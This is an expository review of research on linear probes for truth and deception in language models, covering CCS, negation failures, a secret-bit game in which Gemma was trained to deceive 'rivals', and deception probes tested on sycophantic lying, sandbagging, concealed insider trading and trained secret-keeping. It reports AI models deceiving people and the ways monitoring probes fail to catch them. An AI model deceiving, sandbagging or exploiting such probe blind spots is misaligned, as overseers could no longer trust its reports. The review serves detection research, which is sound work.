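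Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* how the extra word can distinguish the two texts in a pair even though both contain it. The model may represent combinations, such as "positive label with Banana". Suppose that along one direction the positive and negative labels have strengths of 5 and −5 in Banana texts, but 3 and −3 in Shed texts. Normalization subtracts each label's average, 4 or −4, which leaves every Banana pair at +1 and −1 and every Shed pair at −1 and +1. These scores are perfectly consistent within each pair, but they sort the reviews by the extra word.

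In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. CCS and two other label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion well but the review's sentiment badly. A probe fitted to the correct labels still worked, so the activations still encoded the sentiment.

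Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether two words in the prompt match, which is a simpler explanation than CCS having found what Alice believes. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's opinion and once as the label. The meaning given to this feature is as uncertain as the original interpretation, "truth".

In another test, the prompt gave examples of Alice's answers about other texts but not her opinion of the text being tested. In the examples, she named each text's topic correctly unless it was a company, when she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. This result is less certain because Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models.

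### How much the consistency loss contributes

A simpler method uses contrast pairs but no rule of logic. The researcher takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences vary most. In tests by Burns and colleagues, PCA reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) found PCA slightly ahead, at 73.1% against 71.1%, and concluded that the contrast pairs are responsible for the success.

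Fry and colleagues also advise against reading CCS outputs as probabilities. On one set of questions, the probe's scores were far more confident with activations from one part of UnifiedQA than with activations from another, but its accuracy was 52% with the first and 98% with the second.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two losses together and separately on Llama-2-7b. On film reviews, both losses together gave 87% accuracy, the confidence loss alone gave 81%, and the consistency loss alone gave 60%. On a set of simple comparisons, the accuracies were 100%, 100% and 66%, in the same order.

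The consistency loss does so poorly alone because it is easy to satisfy. Along a direction where the activations hardly vary, every score is close to 0.5, so the two scores in each pair add up to about 1. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions where the activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of these, because the two texts in a good contrast pair differ in little else.

CCS can fail even when no one has deliberately added a distraction, if the two texts in a pair differ in something besides truth. Schouten and Bloem tested it on COPA, a set of questions about the likelier cause or effect of an event. For example, the choices after "A man cut in front of me in the long line" are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". CCS usually did little better than chance. The most contrast-consistent direction tracked whether the chosen event was pleasant or unpleasant, and the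 second most consistent direction matched the right answers 70% of the time.

Schouten and Bloem's method returns a ranked list of directions with a score for each, so a researcher can see when several are nearly as consistent as the best one. The researcher still has to look at examples to learn what each direction represents.

### Cluster normalization and later label-free methods

Laurito and colleagues attribute the Banana result to normalizing with one average for all texts, so their repair is to use a separate average for each kind of text. In the example above, the positive labels had strengths of 5 in Banana texts and 3 in Shed texts. Subtracting 5 from the first group and 3 from the second leaves zero in both, so the extra word no longer affects the scores.

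The researcher doesn't have to know about the extra words in advance. The method averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels most of what differs between them, including which text is true. It then clusters these averages, so the clusters reflect what the two texts share, such as "Banana". It normalizes each cluster separately before training the probe.

On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% in the random-word test and from 56% to 77% when the prompt stated Alice's opinion. PCA's accuracy rose from 51% to 81% in the random-word test, but only from 68% to 69% in the opinion test. Across the models they tried, Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

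Cluster normalization didn't fix a third problem, which is that CCS's accuracy depends on the persona in the prompt. With or without normalization, accuracy on a set of tricky factual claims rose from about 66% to 76% when the prompt introduced the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. If CCS measured the model's own knowledge, a fictional professor shouldn't affect its accuracy. Laurito and colleagues say that their method can't separate the model's knowledge from the simulated knowledge of a character.

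Later work used consistency among the model's predictions instead of its activations. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) labeled a set of examples together, searching for labels that the model could predict from one another and that obeyed simple rules, such as that two different answers to one problem can't both be correct. Models trained on these labels matched models trained on correct labels at judging mathematical solutions and common misconceptions. The method did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because this preference was unrelated to the model's existing concept of a good poem.

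That failure was deliberate, but it shows that coherent labels can recover a concept that is already prominent in the model, which may not be the one the user wants. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether a range of methods, including CCS and PCA, recover the intended concept. On a data set of public statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. No method was reliable across their tests.

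### Whether one truth direction works everywhere

These failures might only mean that label-free methods are bad at finding a truth direction that does exist. Researchers can check by using labels to find a direction in one kind of text, then testing whether it still tracks truth in another. This tests for something close to Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard for beliefs.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple affirmative facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, these probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. The probes from the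 middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated sentences.

A score near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5, because it means the probe was tracking something systematically. The early direction plausibly records whether the city and the country belong together. If they do, an affirmative sentence is true and a negated one is false.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction's share was about 0.38 and the other's was about 0.1. At layer 12 both were about 0.33, and by the middle layers the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 would have found a "truth" feature that worked very well except on statements containing "not".

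Even the later direction had limits. Probes trained on simple facts did poorly on sentences that said how many of five cities were in a given country, and probes trained on one-step sums got worse on sums with two or three steps. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, made the direction for simple facts nearly perpendicular to the original. The harder sentences were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the poorer results. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters.

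In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, events in fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

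To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions. They then repeated the questions with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer. The probes did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that test, the experimenters counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. The probes scored about 0.55, whereas a probe for literal truth should have scored near 0 and a probe for honesty near 1.

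A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on each one. The model therefore has a general truth direction that training on one kind of truth had failed to find. Ying and colleagues then removed several general directions from the activations and searched again within each subject. They found more directions that worked well in one subject but performed close to chance in the others. They conclude that the model has general truth directions, directions specific to one subject, and some that cover a few subjects.

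Further training seems to affect how the directions relate to one another. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70-billion-parameter model before chat training, and 0.62 afterwards. Chat models are prone to sycophantic lying, and a lie detector built from ordinary facts would mostly miss it.

The general direction is good evidence for the label-based definition but weaker evidence for the consistency-based one. Ying and colleagues needed labelled examples of sycophancy to find a direction that covered it. They also extracted five general directions at right angles to each other, so several directions may be consistent across everything tested.

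### What consistency can rule out

Consistency tests eliminate many candidates for truth. A feature that records whether a city and a country belong together fails the negation test because it gives high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", which add up to nearly 2 rather than 1. The Banana feature passes the negation test but changes when "Shed" replaces "Banana", even though the swap doesn't affect the review's sentiment. A feature for falsehood passes both tests, since its score is always 1 minus the score for truth. It fails on conjunctions because it gives "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" a higher score than "Paris is in France", and a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts.

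Other people's beliefs are much harder to rule out. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent what various people believe, because this helps predict what those people write. If the beliefs are coherent, they satisfy the same rules as the truth. Collin Burns has suggested there may be only a few features of this kind, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, covering political groups, superstitions, cultures and famous people, but they give no count.

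Even with a short list of candidates, we would still have to choose one, and stricter logical tests could make the choice worse. If the model's own beliefs sometimes contradict each other, the beliefs of a careful imaginary expert would pass more of the tests. Choosing between them requires other evidence. Canavan and colleagues combined label-free methods with correct labels from a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. This sometimes helped on the harder tasks, but not reliably.

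## A truth probe whose labels fit two meanings equally well

Labels can rule out properties that pass consistency tests. The Banana feature, for instance, matches labels for a review's sentiment no better than chance. But labels can't rule out a property that matches them on every example in the data, so a probe trained on labels for truth may track such a property instead of truth.

### An early warning from negated sentences

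Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They trained a probe, a small neural network, on a language model's activations for five of the topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. They argued that the change of topic forces the probe to extract what the model believes, since cues specific to cities won't help with animals.

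However, the sentences on the new topics were of the same kind, and almost none contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was 81–83% on ordinary scientific facts and 37–41% on negated ones, where guessing would give about 50%. The probes had learned something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences but often falsehood in negated ones.

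Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the scientific facts themselves and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. The result is weaker than it looks because negated sentences made up only about 3% of the training data.

Tests with negated statements revealed only one of the properties that can be mistaken for truth on settled questions. This is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein require more than accuracy from a representation of belief.

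### A game with a secret bit

In the early data sets, truth and the other possible meanings of the labels agreed on nearly every sentence. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which two meanings agree on every training example, a condition Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

The prompt gives the model a secret bit, the value (0 or 1) of an "access flag". A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

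| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model has no reason to lie. On these trials, the "true bit" labels are identical to the "prescribed answer" labels. Training uses only the activations and the labels, so it produces the same probe whichever meaning the researcher has in mind. Testing the probe on new ally trials doesn't distinguish the two meanings, because the labels agree there as well.

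On rival trials the labels are opposites, which ties the probe's two AUROCs together. Pair every rival trial whose true bit is 1 with every rival trial whose true bit is 0. The AUROC for truth is the share of pairs in which the first trial has the higher score. For the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the trials whose true bit is 0, so the AUROC is the share of the same pairs in which the second trial has the higher score. One of the two must score higher unless they tie, and a tie adds half a pair to each count. Therefore

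AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

For example, suppose two trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two trials with a true bit of 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The trial with a true bit of 1 scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

The equation depends only on the labels, so it holds for any model and any layer. It also means we would expect a good detector of the prescribed answer to score far below 0.5 when used as a "truth probe" on a deceptive model. Such a score therefore isn't enough to show that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

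### Training on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling allies the truth and for deceiving rivals, until it answered every tested rival falsely. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, so its AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. The activations still carried the true bit, because a second probe, trained on both ally and rival trials with the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same test activations.

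The true bit equals the prescribed answer when an ally asks and its opposite when a rival asks. No weighted sum of "prescribed answer" and "who is asking" gives the true bit in both cases, so a linear probe that gets both kinds of trial right must be using something else in the activations. The second probe therefore can't just be detecting the prescribed answer.

If the model answered with the digit itself, the labels could also fit a third meaning, because a probe might only be predicting which symbol comes next. Jayabahu therefore used a randomized codebook, in which each prompt assigns new letters to the two values, such as L for 0 and K for 1. This makes the letter the model should output almost uncorrelated with the bit it stands for.

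The codebook doesn't distinguish the prescribed answer from the answer the model is about to give. The Gemma model made almost no mistakes, so the two were nearly always the same, and the ally-trained probe could have been tracking either.

The labels also don't determine which meaning a probe learns. In five training set-ups that produced almost complete deception of rivals, the ally-trained probes had AUROCs for truth between 0 and 0.056. On two other models, which learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969, so they mostly tracked the truth. The result can also depend on the layer: in one of the Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe classified truth correctly in the middle layers but had reversed completely by layer 29 of 42.

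### Refitting the probe or freezing it

Researchers who compare a model under several prompts often train a new probe for each one. Jayabahu tested this practice by giving Llama-3.1-8B, without extra training, 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. A single probe, trained on one wording and then frozen, had AUROCs for truth between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. New ally-trained probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own could suggest that some wordings had made truth hard to detect in the model.

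For one wording, the new probe and the frozen probe both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe had 0.986. The model and its activations were identical for both, so the difference came entirely from the probes.

A frozen probe sometimes does worse than a newly trained one. In a harder version of the game, the prompt doesn't give the bit, so the model has to work it out by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of trial in the original game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on the harder version, while a newly trained probe reached 1.000.

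### What the game leaves open

The experiment shows that a linear probe can recover the true bit, but not how much of the improvement from 0.006 to 1.000 came from making the labels disagree. The second probe also had more training data, about 700 examples compared with about 350 for the first, and Jayabahu didn't run the comparison with equal amounts.

The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. The harder version of the game, in which Gemma had to infer the bit, gives some evidence against simple copying. A probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but with an inferred bit it stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only by layer 24. However, none of the models Jayabahu tested reliably deceived rivals in this version. The experiments also don't establish whether the model uses the information the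 probe reads.

A more basic problem with using this remedy to monitor a real system is that it needs labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, and nobody has these for a model that hasn't yet been caught.

### Probes for deception

Truth probes might help catch lies, since a model lies when it asserts something it represents as false. Thormann (2026) calls this the lie detector approach in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. Other researchers train a probe on deception directly.

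Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. They told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They trained a linear probe to detect which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each reply, so the text the probe was trained on stops at a point like "The blue whale is the...", before the sentence becomes true or false. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

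Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for an alarm. When they corrected it, the share caught on one data set fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the earlier AUROC figure, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

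The probe's label could mean "the model intends to deceive", "the model is playing a dishonest character" or "the conversation is about deception", since all three give the same label on every training example. It can't mean "this statement is false", because the same statement appears after both instructions.

Jayabahu gives a formula for how often two such meanings agree when the model writes its own replies. Suppose half the prompts tell the model to be honest and half tell it to lie. The label "told to lie" then agrees with the label "lied" at the rate

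½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to lie]

In the secret-bit game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% of the time under the deceptive one. The two labels therefore agreed on ½ × (0.882 + 0.688) = 78.5% of trials, and the other 21.5% could separate them. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so the labels always agreed and no amount of data from that set-up could have separated them.

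The false alarms suggest that the probes track some of these other meanings. Joshi and colleagues tested the published probes on replies that contained falsehoods but no attempt to deceive. The probes often flagged sarcasm, answers in a "wrong answers only" game, and deceptive lines that a model was rehearsing as an actor or translating. Natarajan and colleagues found many false alarms on fiction. They also told a model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about faulty software before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

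Testing a probe on a new topic, as Azaria and Mitchell did, can only rule out meanings that depend on the topic. In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

### Whether deception is one thing

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices most affect performance. The pair of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The result also fits a more cautious reading, that the probe learns whatever difference the instructions create between the two groups of examples.

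They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten data sets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, while choosing the best specialised probe for each data set gave 0.797. The largest gain was on questions that pressured the model to contradict a fact it had learned, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

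The figure of 0.797 is optimistic, because it depends on choosing each probe after seeing the test results. In a fairer test, Natarajan and colleagues generated artificial examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of them, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Many of the probes' scores were also strongly correlated. The probes seem to detect several kinds of deception rather than a single one, but the kinds overlap a great deal.

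*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports even poorer transfer. Its standard linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.47 on four kinds of deception that differed from the training data. On one of these, in which models denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the AUROC was 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer. A probe trained on half of that data set, using activations from a follow-up question, reached about 0.95 on the other half. Scores as far below 0.5 as 0.13 resemble those from the secret-bit game, but Jayabahu cautions that the game doesn't show what caused failures elsewhere.

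### Attempts to make probes transfer

One response is to look for a better direction in existing data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B. It had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Probes trained on those two data sets reached 0.936 and 0.869 within the same 100 directions of activation space, so these directions contained the information, but the first probe had learned the wrong combination of them.

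Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each of the 100 directions from its most and least active examples, and to judge whether the contrast would carry over to other situations. They kept the 19 most promising directions and trained a new probe on those. The AUROC rose to 0.881 on insider trading but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. The insider trading result is encouraging, but the experiment covers only one model and one source of training data.

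Another response is to train the probe on more varied examples of deception. When Cooney and colleagues tried this across 31 models, it helped on some and hurt on others, and the median balanced accuracy (the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

Cooney and colleagues also tested probes on models trained to keep a secret, which required checking the test labels. A model trained to repeat that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. It may instead have changed its belief or learned to repeat the sentence automatically, and the output is the same in all three cases. Across seven families of such models, the researchers found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

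They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One kind of model believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. On these 13 models, the median balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill method was 0.52, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie. The method did no better when a model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the gender secret, so the difficulty seems to come from the kind of lie and not just from training.

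### What better data can and can't separate

A probe's label separates its meaning only from the alternatives that the training data rules out. If the probe is trained only on ally trials, "the prescribed answer" fits the data as well as "truth" does. Training on both kinds of trial rules out "the prescribed answer", but the label could still mean "the value written in the prompt".

Researchers can try to name an alternative meaning and collect examples that separate it from the one they want. This worked for negation in *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), where training on affirmative sentences alone mixed a general truth direction with one that reverses under negation, and adding negated sentences separated them. The resulting classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. Jayabahu's second probe likewise separated the prescribed answer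 from the intended meaning.

This reply works for alternatives that someone has thought of and can find examples of. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that some alternatives are much harder to separate, because researchers can only train on sentences they can label. If the labels come from textbooks, no example can separate "true" from "asserted in textbooks". The secret-bit game avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the bit, but few of the questions we want to ask a model have answers that an experimenter can set.

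How many alternatives a researcher needs to exclude depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. For the weak hope, a probe that also reacts to role-play may be good enough, because an investigator can read the flagged conversations and dismiss the harmless ones. For the strong hope, a probe would have to support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal". Researchers would want to test such a probe on capable models that lie to protect their own goals, but they don't have labelled examples of those lies.

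## A truth probe that reads features the model does not use

Even if the training labels rule out every other meaning and a probe detects truth, the model may not use the information the probe decodes.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

An early worry was that a good result might reflect the power of the probe rather than the contents of the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

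A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% accurate on the random ones. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its high accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo.

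Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use by removing information from the language model BERT and measuring how well it could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

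BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before any information was removed, an easy task because the words were visible in the input. A probe could read a word's broad part of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing that information cut BERT's accuracy to 62%, compared with 90% when random directions were removed. A probe could also tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, where guessing would give 59%, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt word prediction, though six is a small sample.

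The result for phrases doesn't prove that BERT ignores them. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may keep a second copy of the information or reach the same answer in another way.

### Why a good detector can be a poor way to intervene

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared two kinds of linear probe for whether a statement is true. One was trained by logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier. The other used the difference between the model's average activations on true and false statements. The two probes were about equally accurate, but the direction found by the second had more influence on the model's output.

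For example, suppose a true statement shifts the activation by (1, 0) and a false one shifts it by (−1, 0), while the statement's length adds some multiple of (1, 1). A probe along (1, −1) separates true from false perfectly, because length contributes 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 to its score. But adding (1, −1) to the activation is the same as adding 2 × (1, 0) and subtracting (1, 1), so steering with the probe's direction changes the model's representation of length as well as truth. If true and false statements are equally long on average, the difference between their average activations is (2, 0), and steering with that changes only the representation of truth.

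*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a continuous range of directions between these two types in three model families. The direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered it.

### Splitting a truth probe into latents

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap inside a single truth probe by splitting it into sparse autoencoder latents. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a prompt from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The prompt tells the model to be deceptive and to assess a statement incorrectly, using only the word "True" or "False". In Long and colleagues' tests, the prompt reduced Gemma's accuracy from 98% to 16% on affirmative statements, but only from 96% to 44% on negated ones.

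The probe was the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, whose method separates it from the direction that reverses under negation. At layer 20, it distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the model had been instructed to deceive.

Because a sparse autoencoder approximates the activation h as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, the score of a probe with direction v splits into one term per latent:

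v · h ≈ z₁(v · d₁) + z₂(v · d₂) + z₃(v · d₃) + …

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 latents by the size of v · d, which measures how closely each latent's direction lines up with the probe's. They then ranked the same latents by their influence on the model's answer. For this they used the margin

M = score for "True" − score for "False"

where the scores are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities for the next word. The gradient of M with respect to a latent is the rate at which M changes when the latent's value changes slightly. They averaged the size of this gradient over all the statements.

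The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 latents, though that is about twenty times what chance would produce. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16, 50 and 200 latents.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated three sets of latents of equal size. The shared set contained latents near the top of both rankings. The probe-only set contained those that ranked highest for the probe but not for the gradient, and the random set came from the rest. They counted how often the answer flipped. They also checked coherence, meaning whether the model still answered "True" or "False", and it did every time.

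Ablating 16 shared latents flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. The rate was 6% for probe-only latents and 1% for random ones. Ablating probe-only latents, however, shifted the probe's own score by 24%, compared with 5% for shared latents.

The gap between shared and probe-only latents was smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents using half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. The rates were 12.2% for shared latents and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Probe-only latents therefore have some effect on the answer.

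They also compared several other ways of choosing 16 latents, averaging the results over five runs:

| What they removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared latents | 12.1% | 5% |
| Latents closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16% |
| Latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random latents | 0.8% | 0.2% |

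The first row accounts for how active each latent is. A latent with v · d = 0.9 and a typical value of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with v · d = 0.3 and a value of 2 adds 0.6. A ranking by direction alone puts the first latent higher, although the second contributes more to the score. Removing the probe's direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction as a whole affects the model, but this doesn't show that the latents most closely aligned with it are responsible.

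The low score for the largest gradients is also a reason not to treat the 12% overlap as a measure of how much of the probe is causally relevant. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a latent with a large gradient may hardly ever be active, so the second ranking doesn't list what the model uses.

Which latents a probe reads may depend on how the probe was trained. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes with different penalties on large weights, and all of them were at least 98% accurate on the training data. Yet the probe with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of its 30 most important latents with the probe that had no penalty. For a different probe, which detected cheating in code, the sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of the signal, so ablating latents could show little about that probe. The main result comes from one model, one layer and one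 sparse autoencoder, and ablation also has faults.

### What the flipped answers say about "truth"

Removing the shared latents didn't make the model honest. In a test with 16 shared latents and 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. If these latents had been causing the deception, removing them should have raised accuracy towards the 96–98% that Gemma reaches without the deceptive instruction.

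The split of 86 to 4 is less one-sided than it looks, because the model originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. If every answer had been equally likely to flip, we would expect about 80 changes to "False" and 10 to "True".

Tiwari and colleagues think that the shared latents carry evidence that a statement is true, so removing them makes the model more likely to answer "False". The accuracy figures give this some support. Accuracy fell by the equivalent of 58 answers, so about 74 of the 90 flips made a correct answer wrong and 16 made a wrong answer correct. At least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" must therefore have been on true statements, even though most of the model's "True" answers had been on false statements.

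But the same pattern could appear if the latents promoted the word "True" regardless of the statement. The model was instructed to deny true statements, so its preference for "True" was probably weaker on those, and a small push towards "False" would reverse its answers to them first. A codebook like Jayabahu's, which assigns new letters to the two answers in every prompt, could help separate these explanations.

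"Truth" is a reasonable name for what the direction detects, but it is misleading as a description of the direction's effect because it suggests that changing the direction would change the model's honesty. Under the causal-role definition, "favours answering True" fits these results better.

### States that matter but are hard to read

Conversely, a state can affect the output even when a probe recovers little from it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both cases in a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches and produces the final answer. They trained the model to count one to ten black shapes on a grid, and it did so perfectly.

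They then used interchange interventions on pairs of images, such as one with shapes A and B and one with only A. In the middle layers, they copied the activation for A's patch from the two-shape image into the same position in the one-shape image. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although the patch showed the same shape in both images. The activation must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image.

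Linear probes could not read the count accurately from those middle-layer patches. They could read it with more than 90% accuracy from the patches in the final layers, but swapping the patches there no longer changed the answer. Probes also exceeded 90% accuracy on the CLS token in the middle layers, well before the layers where swapping that token had any effect.

| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
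|---|---|---|
| Patch containing a shape | Hard to decode, affects the answer | Easy to decode, no effect |
| CLS | Easy to decode, no effect | Easy to decode, affects the answer |

Huang and Chang suggest that the CLS token is still collecting information from the patches in the middle layers, so later layers overwrite whatever an experimenter puts into it. By the final layers, the token has finished collecting and the patches no longer matter. They describe this explanation as preliminary.

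The middle-layer patches may hold only part of the count. When Huang and Chang moved a patch from a three-shape image into a one-shape image, the answer rose to 2 but never reached 3. A linear probe could also miss a count that the model stores in a more complicated form. In either case, a researcher who used probes to choose which activations to study would have overlooked these patches.

### When a correlate is enough

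Someone who uses a probe only to flag danger, not to explain what causes it, may not care whether the model uses the features the probe reads. Barez and colleagues make this argument about the sleeper-agent detector.

The best practical evidence comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). It trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Such probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations they read. When the probe was unsure, about 8% of the time, a language model made the decision, and this combination had a lower error rate than either method alone. Building and using the probes did not require evidence that Gemini uses the directions they read.

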